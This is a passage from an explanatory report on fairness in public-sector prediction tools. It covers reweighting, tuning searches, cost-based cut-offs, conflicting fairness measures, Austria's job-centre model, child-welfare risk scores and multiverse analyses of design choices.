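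Equalizing the rates in the training data helps only if the original difference was misleading or the office has decided that it shouldn't count. Suppose checkers had followed tips to the most suspicious people in group A but checked a random sample of group B, and that the true rate is 40% in both groups. Reweighting then removes a false difference, although both rates end up too high. Now suppose instead that checkers were too harsh on group A, and that 80 of its 240 positive labels are wrong. The true rates are again equal, but reweighting gives all 240 labels the same weight of 0.8, so the model still learns from the wrong ones.

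The difference may also be real. If the application form exists only in group B's language, people in group A may well make more mistakes. Reweighting would then make the model underestimate group A's risk and overestimate group B's. Some of the 150 monthly checks would move to group B, where they would find fewer mistakes. People in group A would face fewer needless checks, but they would lose money whenever a skipped check would have found an underpayment. Translating the form would probably help them more.

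The office cannot tell from the formula which of these situations it is in. Liang, Hsieh and Lee criticise the standard method for considering only the sensitive attribute, and calculate weights from other features as well. If group A includes many self-employed people, whose income is hard to report, a builder may want to allow for that part of the difference, but somebody still has to decide whether self-employment is a fair explanation. The standard method is easy to apply without this discussion. The software toolkit AIF360 offers it as a ready-made function, and the user only has to name the privileged and unprivileged groups. Amsterdam used reweighting on the model for its welfare check.

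### Searching for accuracy and fairness together

A builder can make fairness an objective of the tuning search instead of changing the data. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes* (2024) cites recent studies in which penalties like λ had a significant effect on common fairness measures. Tuning for accuracy alone will therefore also determine how fair the model is, without anyone checking.

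Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, combined the two goals in one score:

α × performance + (1 − α) × fairness

The number α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the weight given to performance. The builder must also choose a fairness measure, because common measures conflict when base rates differ between groups.

Suppose the benefits office's search finds two models that each flag 150 applications. Model X finds 60 mistakes, and its false positive rates for migrants and others are 8 percentage points apart. Model Y finds 50, with a gap of 3 points. If the office chooses Y, it gives up 10 correct flags to narrow the gap by 5 points, or 2 correct flags per point. Choosing X means that it thinks narrowing the gap by a point is worth less than 2 correct flags. Because both models flag 150 applications, Y also puts 10 more people with correct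 applications through a check.

The choice of α fixes in advance how many correct flags a one-point reduction in the gap is worth. Take sensitivity as performance (0.60 for X and 0.50 for Y) and one minus the gap as fairness (0.92 and 0.97). With α at 0.5, X wins by 0.76 to 0.735. The two models tie when α is one third, and at 0.3 Y wins narrowly. Cruz and colleagues' default of 0.5 looks neutral, but here it treats a one-point reduction in the gap as worth one correct flag. An office that would gladly give up two correct flags for that reduction would never see model Y if the search used this default and reported only its winner.

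Cruz and colleagues tested their method on more than 500,000 applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent. Four of the five researchers worked for Feedzai, which supplies fraud-detection models. The team measured fairness by dividing the lowest false positive rate in any age group by the highest, so that 1 means equal rates. The ordinary search produced models that caught 68.4% of the fraud on average, with a fairness ratio of 0.35, which means honest applicants in the worst-treated age group were almost three times as likely to be refused as those in the best-treated one. The fairness-aware search raised the ratio to 0.74 but caught 64.0% of the fraud, missing about four more frauds in every 100. The bank would have approved 411 more accounts a month for honest older people.

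In the version that produced this result, the software set α automatically from the average performance and fairness of the models it had tried. The builder doesn't have to choose α, but the weight given to fairness then depends on which models the search happened to include. The researchers suggest a better procedure for cases where nobody has agreed on how much performance to give up for fairness. The builder shows stakeholders every model that no other model beats on both goals, a set called the Pareto frontier, and lets them choose.

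The search can also go wrong for small groups. To save computing time, it starts with 81 combinations of settings, trains each on about 1.2% of the records, and gives more data only to the best third, then to the best third of those. This is reasonable with half a million records. But if the benefits office had 12,000 past applications, the first slice would contain about 150 applications and 15 mistakes, far too few to compare error rates between groups. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) also point out in *One Model Many Scores* that an adaptive search concentrates on promising combinations, so its records are unsuitable for working out how much any single setting mattered.

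### How much accuracy fairness costs

Whether an agency has to worry about the price depends on how steep it is. For years, much of the research on algorithmic fairness assumed that a fairer model must be a less accurate one. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested this on four problems in which an organisation could help only a limited number of people or projects:

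- mental-health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for the 10,000 students most likely to drop out of school in San Salvador
- advice for 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their target on a crowdfunding site

Without adjustment, the models' sensitivity differed greatly between groups. In Johnson County it was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and in San Salvador the difference between students of normal age for their grade and older students reached 250%. The team then gave each group its own cut-off to equalize sensitivity while keeping the list the same length, and tested the result on later data. The share of correct selections changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four cases, which is at most 5 people on Johnson County's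 list of 500.

Tuning alone would not have achieved this. In the team's first experiment in Johnson County, every model had a large gap before the adjustment, so choosing the fairest one would still have left a large gap. Cruz and colleagues found much fairer models by searching, but they used a different measure and different data.

Rodolfa and colleagues think the models lost little accuracy partly because the lists were short. Near the top of a ranking, people just below the cut-off are almost as likely to be true cases as those just above it. If an office replaces 20 people, 9 of them true cases, with 20 others, 8 of them true cases, it loses only one true case. They expect the loss to grow when an agency goes further down the list, or when the model predicts much worse for one group. The San Salvador list held about 3% of students, while the benefits office flags 15% of applicants and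 Allegheny's high-risk label covered about 24% of reports, so neither agency can assume that the result applies. All four problems concerned offers of help or safety inspections. When an agency investigates parents, the main worry may be false positives, which the team did not try to equalise.

Stronger evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and fairness comes from property tax in the United States. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, used 26 million home sales from 95% of counties. Assessors tend to value cheap homes too high and expensive ones too low, so owners of cheap homes pay too large a share of the tax. The team built two LASSO models for each of 2,059 counties, one using three facts about each property and the other using all the facts available. Between the first model and the second, accuracy and fairness both changed significantly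 in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. Adding neighbourhood census data to the counties' existing valuations had a significant effect in 238 of 1,619 counties, and accuracy and fairness both improved in 229 of those.

When a model has little information about a house, it estimates a value close to the local average, which is too high for a cheap house. Better information corrects both the error and the unfairness. A heavy LASSO penalty also pulls estimates towards the average, so in this setting a builder who follows the one-standard-error rule might make the tax less fair.

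But the result depends on how Smith and colleagues define fairness. They compare each valuation with the price the home sold for, so a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly fair. A hotline tool has no comparable measure, because it predicts a court's decision, which may itself be unfair. They also compared their models with fairly crude ones, and warn that a trade-off between accuracy and fairness may reappear once an agency has made the easy improvements. They name child welfare among the areas where other researchers have found such a trade-off. Even in property tax, greater accuracy can increase unfairness. Successful appeals correct real errors in valuations, but mostly for owners of expensive homes. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

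The evidence gives builders good reason to look for a fairer model before assuming that it will be much less accurate, but they still need to measure the difference. When fairness does reduce accuracy, people disagree about whether to accept the loss. In *From Awareness to Action* (2026), a survey of about 70 public-health researchers, 84% accepted some loss of accuracy for fairness, but only 6% accepted a significant loss, and 10% rejected any trade-off. By contrast, participants in *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) significantly preferred the option with high bias and no inaccuracy for prison, mortgage and insurance decisions, though they had no clear favourite for hiring. Labels like "high bias" don't show how many people would be affected, so the benefits office would get a more useful answer by asking applicants whether they would accept ten more missed mistakes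 a month to narrow the gap from 8 points to 3.

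## Setting cut-offs, fairness measures and the way scores are shown

A tuned model gives each application a probability of containing a mistake, but somebody has to decide how high that probability must be before an official acts. That decision depends on how bad it is to flag a correct application and how bad it is to miss a mistake.

### From the costs of error to a cut-off

Take an application that has a probability p of containing a mistake. If the benefits office flags it, the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong flag. If the office leaves it alone, the expected loss is p × the cost of a miss. The two losses are equal when p equals this cut-off:

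t = cost of a wrong flag / (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

Above t, flagging does less harm than not flagging. Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| Judgement about the errors | Calculation | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Both are equally bad | 1 / (1 + 1) | 0.5 |
| A wrong flag is four times as bad | 4 / (4 + 1) | 0.8 |
| A miss is four times as bad | 1 / (1 + 4) | 0.2 |

An office can easily leave out costs that other people bear. Suppose a check takes €100 of staff time and a missed mistake costs the public €500. Catching the mistake would have taken €100 of staff time, so missing it is €400 worse than flagging it. If the office counts only staff time as the cost of a wrong flag, the cut-off is 100 / (100 + 400), or 20%. If it also values the weeks that a family waits for its money at €100, the cut-off rises to 200 / (200 + 400), or 33%.

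The formula can also be used in reverse, which helps when people find it hard to say how bad an error is. By flagging 150 applications instead of 300, the office misses 20 more mistakes but avoids checking 130 people whose applications are correct. This means it is treating a miss as less than 6.5 times as bad as a wrong flag. Officials and applicants can discuss whether they agree without seeing any algebra.

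In child protection, the ratios can become extreme. A study of caseworkers' discussions by Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues reports that children given the top score of 20 by a tool in Douglas County, Colorado, had a 35% chance of being out of their homes within two years, compared with less than 5% for children scoring below 9. An agency that investigated a child solely because of a 35% risk would be treating a miss as at least 1.9 times as bad as a needless investigation (65 / 35), which many people would accept. At a 5% risk, it would be treating a miss as at least 19 times as bad (95 / 5).

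These calculations assume that a flag prevents the harm. If an investigation prevents only half of the harm, the formula should give a miss half as much weight, and the cut-off should be higher. The calculations also assume that an error does the same harm in every case, although a delayed payment hurts a family without savings more than a family with some.

### When staff time sets the cut-off

Many agencies never estimate these costs and flag as many cases as their staff can handle, so the cut-off moves with the workload. In a normal month, the 150th application on the benefits office's list might have a 15% risk. In a month with 1,500 applications, the 150th might have a 22% risk. An applicant with an 18% risk would be checked in the normal month but not in the busy one.

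The office should still calculate the cost-based cut-off and compare the two. If that cut-off is 20% and only 110 applications score above it, the last 40 checks do more harm than good by the office's own estimates, and staff could spend that time answering applicants' questions. If 250 applications score above it, the office has a good argument for hiring.

A county can also decide in advance what share of cases to flag. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Version 1 of the Allegheny tool labelled the riskiest 15% of calls, those with a score of 18 or more, as "mandatory". The 15% figure alone does not show how likely removal is at the cut-off, or how false alarms would have to be weighed against missed cases to justify that cut-off.

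### Correcting for a different base rate

A cost-based cut-off works only if the probabilities are accurate, and they won't be if the outcome was more common in the training data than it is among the people the tool will score. In Rotterdam, the two rates were about 50% and 21%. A builder can correct for this by working with odds, the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite:

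corrected odds = model's odds × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in training)

Suppose a model trained on such data gives a recipient a 60% risk, which is odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. The base-rate odds are 0.21 / 0.79, or 0.27, in the city and 0.5 / 0.5, or 1, in the training data. The corrected odds are therefore 1.5 × 0.27, or about 0.4, which is a probability of 29%. With a cut-off of 50%, the city would flag this person before the correction but not after.

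The correction works because a model's odds combine the base rate in its training data with the effect of the person's features. The formula replaces that base rate with the real one and leaves the effect of the features unchanged. It also undoes a class weight. When the benefits office counted each mistake nine times, an application with a 25% risk got a score of 75%, or odds of 3. The real base-rate odds are 1 to 9 and the weighted odds are 1 to 1, so the builder multiplies 3 by 1/9 to get odds of 1/3, which is a 25% risk.

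The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so an office that always flags the top 150 will flag the same people. It also works only if the training data contain too many rule-breakers but are otherwise representative. In Rotterdam, uneven selection probably also distorted how the model used some features, which no single multiplication can fix. A builder can test the corrected scores on a random sample. Of the people who score about 30%, roughly 30 in 100 should have broken a rule, both overall and within each group.

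### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with accurate probabilities and one cut-off for everybody, the tool's errors can fall unevenly. Suppose two groups each send the office 1,000 applications. Applicants' mistakes are twice as common in group B, perhaps because the form is not in its language. The tool has the same sensitivity (60%) and false discovery rate (40%) in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
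|---|---|---|
| Applications with a mistake | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Correct applications | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40 / 900 = 4.4% | 80 / 800 = 10% |
| False positive share | 40 / 1,000 = 4% | 80 / 1,000 = 8% |

The office can truthfully say that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an applicant from group B can point out that people in that group who fill in the form correctly are more than twice as likely to face a check as those in group A. The tool would meet the office's 5% ceiling on the false positive share for group A but exceed it for group B.

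The same arithmetic applies to any tool. The number of correct flags is the number of true cases times the sensitivity. Multiplying that by FDR / (1 − FDR), where FDR is the false discovery rate, gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the number of people who should not be flagged then gives:

false positive rate = base-rate odds × FDR / (1 − FDR) × sensitivity

The false positive rate is 0.111 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 4.4%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 10%, for group B. If base rates differ and the tool makes any wrong flags, two groups with equal sensitivity and equal false discovery rates must have different false positive rates. The office can equalise both the false discovery and false positive rates across the groups only by letting sensitivity differ. Group B's sensitivity would have to fall from 60% to about 27%, so the tool would find 53 of that group's 200 mistakes. Any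 applicants losing money because of the mistakes it missed would continue to lose it.

The formula allows one measure to improve without another getting worse. Suppose the tool had started with 120 wrong flags in group B alongside its 120 correct ones. Half of the group's flags would be wrong, and its false positive rate would be 15%. If better records then cut the wrong flags to 80, the gap in false discovery rates would fall from 10 percentage points to zero, and the gap in false positive rates would fall from 10.6 points to 5.6. Translating the form might do more, because if it lowered group B's base rate to 10%, all the measures could be equal.

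An office can also narrow the gap in false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for group B, but this needs a justification. A cut-off of 20% for group A implies that a miss is 4 times as bad as a wrong flag, while a cut-off of 30% for group B implies that it is only 2.3 times as bad. The difference would be reasonable if checks took much longer for people who need an interpreter, or if a random sample showed that the model overstated group B's risk. Without such a reason, the office would treat two applicants with the same risk differently because of their group.

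Which fairness measure matters most depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. When an agency offers scarce help, as in the projects that Rodolfa and colleagues studied, the main worry is missing people who need it, so sensitivity is a natural choice. When a flag leads to an intrusive check, the agency should look at wrong flags, but it still has to decide whether to measure them as a share of all applicants, of correct applications or of flagged applications. Amsterdam had to choose both a cut-off and a fairness measure for its welfare check. An agency can also ask stakeholders to choose the measure.

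Allegheny's builders calculated a separate AUC for each group, which cannot detect whether a model raises one group's scores relative to another's. If a model added the same amount to every Black child's risk score, Black children would move up the combined list, but their order relative to each other would not change, and neither would the AUC for either group. The ACLU's auditors therefore also calculated a cross-group AUC, which compares children who were later removed in one group with children who were not removed in the other. By that measure, the tool performed significantly worse for Black people.

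### Austria's job-centre model

In Austria, a model's cut-offs were to determine which job seekers got help and what kind. The public employment service, AMS, began developing a system in 2016 to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work, and planned to make it mandatory for its advisers from January 2021.

According to a judgment by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the model used ten facts: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, earlier career, the regional labour market and the length of the current spell with the service. From these it calculated the probability that a person would be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. Two cut-offs then divided job seekers into three groups. The trade publication PPC Land reports what each group was to receive.

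| Estimated chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|
| High | Rapid placement in a job |
| Medium | Intensive support, with every service available |
| Low | 90–95% of support measures, but no expensive specialised training |

An error at the upper cut-off means either leaving someone without help they need or spending money on someone who would have found a job anyway. An error at the lower cut-off can deprive a person of a training course that would have led to work. The relative seriousness of errors in each direction need not be the same at both cut-offs.

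A lower score can therefore help one person and harm another. In a hypothetical case, the formula lowers a woman's estimated odds of finding work by a fifth. A man is then given a 50% chance, and a woman with an otherwise identical record is given 44%. This changes her treatment only if a cut-off lies between the two figures. She gets more support than the man if it is the upper cut-off, but loses access to the expensive courses if it is the lower one.

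The choice of outcome also matters because a person's chance of finding work is different from how much a course would improve it. Suppose a course would raise one person's chance from 20% to 50% and another's from 50% to 60%. The first person would gain three times as much, but a service that reserves the course for people with medium chances may give it to the second.

AMS was unusually open about the method. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) documented the variables, their categories and the formula that combined them, so outsiders could see that sex, age and health counted. In its defence, AMS argued that it already used these characteristics to target its support programmes, and that employment history had the strongest influence on the result. *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (BMASGK, 2019), a leaflet from the responsible ministry,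 described the grouping as the model's suggestion and promised an outside evaluation of the model's introduction.

The categories were coarse, however. AMS's explanation for clients shows three levels of education, the highest of which combines university graduates with people who had only finished upper secondary school. Health problems and care duties were each recorded only as yes or no. The model also left out motivation, addiction, debt and housing, so advisers had to allow for these themselves.

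Austria's data protection authority objected mainly to the system's legal basis. In August 2020 it banned the system from the start of 2021 unless AMS found a suitable legal basis for it. It argued that profiling creates new information about a person and so has to be explicitly authorised by law. It also thought that the model amounted to automated decision-making, which European data protection law generally prohibits when it significantly affects people. Only internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, and the authority could not rule out that some of them would just adopt the score.

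A lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, annulled the ban in December 2020, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that decision three years later. It relied on a judgment the European Court of Justice had issued two weeks earlier about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Under that judgment, calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. An adviser's formal right to decide was therefore not enough to make the system lawful, and the lower court had to establish how heavily advisers relied on the score in practice.

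On 1 September 2025, the lower court again ruled for AMS. According to PPC Land, it found that advisers had to interview each job seeker first and could correct the model's result, and that the software could not overwrite their corrections. Local offices also monitored whether advisers routinely accepted its results. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court allowed no ordinary appeal but left open an extraordinary one.

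In autumn 2020, before it won the case, AMS had deleted the data and everything it had developed, losing almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million, its head Johannes Kopf said in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Kopf saw the ruling as proof that AMS had acted lawfully but said it would not revive the system. The court's reasoning depends on advisers using their freedom to disagree with the system, but the planned mandatory use never began, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed under everyday time pressure.

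### One score for a whole household

What the screen shows officials may affect whether they disagree with a score. Allegheny's screeners see only the highest score in a household or a label based partly on it. The ACLU's auditors describe an invented family whose children are 5, 10 and 15 years old and score 5, 10 and 18, respectively. The report being screened concerns the youngest. The software could show the screener all three scores, only the youngest child's 5, or only the oldest child's 18. Under the county's rules, it labels the whole family "high-risk".

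Under those rules, the auditors found that 33% of Black households and 20% of other households in the county's records from 2010 to 2014 would have received the high-risk label. Like the county, they counted a household as Black if the records described at least one person in the report as Black. When they looked at each child's own score instead, the shares of Black and other families were similar at every score except 1 and 20.

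Scoring a household by its highest-scoring child raises household scores, because each additional child is another chance of a high score. About 15% of the children in the comparison data score 18 or more. If three siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one scored that high would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. Siblings' records overlap, so the real effect is smaller. Black households had higher scores on average than other households with the same number of children, so larger families don't explain the racial gap.

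The county has reasonable grounds for showing the highest score. It required staff to assess every child in a report long before it had the tool, and it has called its own labelling of alleged victims "somewhat arbitrary". A screener who saw only the 5 would also miss a sibling at much higher risk. However, the "high-risk" label alone doesn't show that the alleged victim has a low score. Showing every child's score would avoid both problems but make the screen busier.

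The builders also mostly tested the tool on individual children, although screeners see one result per household. When the auditors measured performance by household, they sometimes found a lower AUC, a higher false positive rate and larger racial gaps. Builders should therefore test a tool on the unit that officials act on.

### How officials treat the scores they see

The scale from 1 to 20 can mislead. It ranks children, so equal steps in score don't mean equal differences in risk. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that two children who both score 19 may differ more in risk than a child who scores 6 and one who scores 10. A score of 20 may also suggest that removal is nearly certain, although in Douglas County it meant a 35% chance.

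The study by Eiermann and colleagues, published in January 2026, describes how caseworkers there used such numbers. The county randomly assigned some teams to see the score and recorded their meetings. The researchers transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. Teams discussed each report and reached a view before looking at the score. The screen showed the score on a dial, along with a chart of the removal rate at each score.

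Caseworkers talked about the score but never about the removal rates. They disregarded middling scores, which didn't help them decide whether to investigate. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". They accepted a score without question if it agreed with their view, but otherwise they usually looked for a fault in the tool, such as giving too much weight to old records or not accounting for the current allegation. They dismissed one report despite a score of 19 because the concerns in it were in the past.

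Only two decisions changed because of a score, a 16 in one case and a 20 in the other, and both times the team became more cautious about dismissing the report. The researchers found no significant relationship between scores and decisions, but with so few reports, the result is still consistent with a child who scores ten points more than another having up to about 80% higher odds of an investigation. The tool was also new, staff knew that researchers were recording them, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials.

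A much larger trial found a clearer effect, again mainly at the top of the scale. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 children reported to child protection in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps. The fall in reports is encouraging, but part of it could reflect that children in foster care no longer live with the parents who might be reported.

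Once they had the tool, Allegheny's screeners investigated a much larger share of the highest-scoring children. Douglas County's caseworkers responded less strongly to theirs. Allegheny's software defaults to an investigation for those children, while Douglas County's tool made no recommendations and staff consulted it only after forming their own view. The default and the timing probably explain part of the difference, although the counties also differ in many other ways.

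A builder who wants officials to use their own judgement could therefore show the score late and without a default. Showing it early and with a default could give the model more influence over decisions, but the builder should then expect its errors to affect more families. Adding a percentage beside a prominent score may achieve little, since Douglas County's caseworkers ignored the percentage they were shown. The benefits office could instead replace the score with a sentence such as "4 in 10 flagged applications contain a mistake". Before choosing a display, it could have officials review the same old files with randomly assigned displays, and count how many correct applications they would send for a check under each.

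## Testing which choices change the results

The benefits office has made well over a dozen choices, too many to discuss publicly one by one. Only some of them substantially change who gets a letter. To identify those, the team can run a multiverse analysis, which means listing every choice with its plausible alternatives, building a model for every combination, and comparing the results. Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced the method in psychology in 2016, after other researchers had repeated many published studies and failed to get the same results.

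### Dividing the variation among the choices

Suppose the office tests two choices with two options each. It can fill blank employment histories with "never worked" or estimate them from similar applicants, and it can flag 150 or 300 applications. It builds all four models and measures the percentage-point gap between the false positive rates of migrants and others in each.

| | 150 flags | 300 flags | Average |
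|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in "never worked" | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| Estimate from similar applicants | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 10 | 8 |

The total variation is the average squared distance from the overall mean of 8, which is (0² + 8² + 4² + 4²) / 4 = 24. The row averages are 4 points from the mean, so the method of filling blanks accounts for 4² = 16, or two thirds of the total. The column averages are 2 points from the mean, so the number of flags accounts for 2² = 4, or one sixth. The remaining sixth is an interaction, which means the effect of one choice depends on the other. Flagging more people doubles the gap with the first filling method but doesn't change it with the second, estimation, so a team that had already chosen estimation would have concluded that the number of flags has no effect on the gap.

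Many analysts instead run a regression with the choices as features. According to *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), this usually assumes that the effects of the choices add together, so it misses interactions. Each choice's share of the variation is also relative, so a large share can reflect a small difference. If the four gaps ran only from 4.0 to 4.3 points, one choice could still account for two thirds of the variation, but the difference would be too small to need debate.

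### An experiment with 61,440 models

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson and colleagues adapted the method to fairness. They used US census survey data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 to predict who had public health coverage. They varied nine design choices.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive features to leave out | None, race, sex, both | 4 |
| Racial groups to drop from training | None, or one of four selections | 5 |
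| Scaling of numbers | Yes, no | 2 |
| Age | Exact, ten-year bands, three or four equal-sized bands | 4 |
| Income | Exact, $10,000 bands, three or four equal-sized bands | 4 |
| Coding of ordered categories | One number, separate yes-or-no columns | 2 |
| Type of model | Two regressions, two tree methods | 4 |
| Split into training and test records | Random, or balanced by outcome, race or both | 4 |
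| Cut-off | A score of 0.5, or a fixed 10% or 25% of people | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 61,440 models. For each model, the team found the largest gap between any two of nine racial groups in sensitivity and in false positive rate, then recorded the larger of the two gaps. The result ranges from 0, when all groups have the same rates, to 1, when either rate is 0% in one group and 100% in another.

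The gaps covered the full range from 0 to 1 and were only weakly related to how well the models predicted. The team measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, and its correlation with the gap was 0.149. Most models had similar F1 scores but very different gaps, so a builder who looked only at performance could not have told whether a model's gap was large or small.

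The method of splitting the records into training and test data accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the gap. The interaction between the split and the cut-off accounted for 31.3%, and the cut-off alone for 8.1%. No other choice or combination reached 1%. Acting on a fixed 10% of people produced the least fair models when the split was balanced by outcome, but the fairest ones on average with any other split.

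### How much of the spread is noise

The split matters most, which is surprising because it seems like a routine step. The likely reason is the fairness measure, which compares only the two groups furthest apart. The smallest racial group made up about one in 10,000 people in the data.

Suppose a model catches 60% of true cases in every group, and the test data contain just two true cases from the smallest group. The model has a 36% chance of catching both, which would put that group's measured sensitivity at 100%, 40 points above the other groups. It has a 16% chance of missing both, which would put the group 60 points below the others. The test would therefore show a gap of at least 40 points more than half the time, even though the model is equally sensitive for every group. Because the split determines which members of the smallest groups end up in the test data, it can change the measured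 gap substantially even when the model's performance stays the same.

Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis five times with different random splits and found much the same spread and the same leading choices, which makes a one-off fluke unlikely. But each repetition compared four different test sets, one for each way of splitting the data, so noise from tiny groups would have reappeared every time.

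Some of the zeros are also suspect, because a model that flags nobody treats all groups alike and gets a perfect 0. The lowest F1 score in the experiment was 0, so at least one model found no true cases.

The team also included options that a careful builder would reject, such as training only on the two largest racial groups, to show what these practices do. That was reasonable for a demonstration, but it widens the spread of results. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes a similar dispute about a political science study with 3.6 billion combinations. Katrin Auspurg objected that most of those combinations were inferior, so the study overstated how uncertain the results were.

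Simson and colleagues claim only that such choices can matter, and the experiment supports that claim. They make no general claim about which choices matter. The 37.5% figure describes one dataset and one fairness measure, so an agency shouldn't assume that its own split matters as much.

### Making an unchanged model look fair

In a second study, the team varied only how it tested the models. It compared either white people with everyone else combined or each racial group separately. It either kept or removed racial groups excluded from some models' training data. It tested on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles, San Francisco or citizens only. This gives 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways of evaluating the same model.

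For 94.5% of the models, the fairness gap varied by at least 0.9 across the 28 evaluations, and for 5.8% it ranged from 0 to 1. Two models that the researchers examined closely had gaps of 0.638 and 1.000 under the main evaluation, but both had a gap of 0 under another.

An agency could exploit this without lying. Suppose the benefits office wrongly flags 14% of correct applications from migrants and 6% of those from other people, a gap of 8 percentage points. In the harbour district, which has an interpreter, the rates are 7% and 6%. The office could test the model only on applications from that district and report a gap of one point. Simson and colleagues call this "fairness hacking", by analogy with researchers who try analyses until one gives a significant result.

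Tiny groups also inflate these figures, especially within a single city, so an agency with larger groups would probably have less room for manipulation. It would still have some, as the careless merging of groups in published research suggests. To guard against this, the agency can commit to its main evaluation before seeing any results and report the other plausible ones beside it. This takes little work because nobody has to refit the model.

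### What changed for German jobseekers

Research on jobseekers in Germany gives a better idea of how a choice affects results when the options are realistic and the groups are large. *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling* (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 303,724 people with 643,690 spells of unemployment between 2010 and 2016 to predict which spells would last more than a year. Of these spells, 15.2% did. The models were for research only, and Germany relies mainly on caseworkers' judgement. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), which uses the same kind of records, also evaluates a hypothetical system.

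Bach and colleagues compared a plain logistic regression, one with a penalty on its weights, a random forest and gradient boosting, which XGBoost uses. They tested the models on 89,710 spells from 2016 and flagged either the 10% or the 25% with the highest risk. The table shows how much of one model's list also appeared on the other's, calculated from the overlap they report.

| Models compared | AUC | Shared, top 10% | Shared, top 25% |
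|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest and boosting | 0.763 and 0.770 | 79% | 90% |
| Penalised regression and boosting | 0.760 and 0.770 | 72% | 84% |
| Plain regression and boosting | 0.700 and 0.770 | 62% | 69% |

Penalised regression and boosting performed almost equally well. Their top 10% lists included 27% and 29%, respectively, of the spells that became long-term. But of the 8,972 spells on each list, about 2,530 were missing from the other. If everyone flagged had been given a training course, the builder's choice of method would have decided who got roughly one course in four.

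The choice of model also changed the share of non-Germans among those flagged, even though none of the main models used nationality. Non-Germans accounted for 21% of the spells in the plain regression's top 25%, compared with 12% for boosting. That gap overstates how much freedom the builder had, because the plain regression was clearly the worst predictor. The penalised regression's share was 15%, and its gap with boosting amounts to roughly 700 of the 22,428 flagged spells.

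Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*, examined fairness in the same records. They built 16 models by varying the method, the years of training data, and whether the model used sex and nationality. They applied three cut-off rules to each model, which gave 48 sets of flags for each of two test years. One rule flagged the top 10%, another flagged the top 25%, and the third flagged the middle half, loosely following the Austrian plan to concentrate support on people with medium chances.

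The method and the cut-off rule mattered most. The models flagged non-Germans less often than Germans under the two high-risk rules but considerably more often under the middle rule, although the two groups had similar rates of long-term unemployment. Under the high-risk rules, the models also missed more of the non-Germans who went on to be unemployed for over a year. So whether non-Germans got more or less than their share of help would have depended on whom the service chose to target, and officials might regard that choice as purely a question of budgets.

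These results differ from the American ones, where the type of model alone explained almost nothing, so an agency has to test its own pipeline. Kern and colleagues also list 13 design decisions and report that they tried alternatives fully for four, partly for two and not at all for seven, including all five preprocessing decisions. They prepared the data in only one way, so their study can't show that preprocessing was harmless.

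### Two readings of model multiplicity

The overlapping lists are another example of model multiplicity, in which models with similar accuracy treat people differently. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, describe it as arbitrariness across the "good models" that a team might plausibly deploy, and link it to the choices made in designing those models.

Having several models that predict equally well can be seen as an opportunity, because an agency can pick the one that treats groups most equally without losing accuracy. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) attributes this argument to Emily Black, who connects it to American discrimination law. An organisation will struggle to justify the model it used if a fairer one of equal quality was available. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) cites the further argument that the firm,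 not the person who complains, should have to search for that model. That seems right for agencies too, since an applicant has neither the records nor the means to build an alternative. There is some evidence that such models exist. In a study of profiling in employment services, Achterhold and colleagues found that most methods of reducing bias made the models fairer without making them perform worse.

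But the model with the smallest measured gap may look fairer than it is. If an office builds 400 models whose true gap is 5 points, and chance typically moves each measured gap by about 1 point, the best of the 400 will show a gap of around 2 points by luck alone. Simson and colleagues advise against simply choosing the combination with the best fairness score. An office that chooses a model this way should at least measure it again on applications not used in the search.

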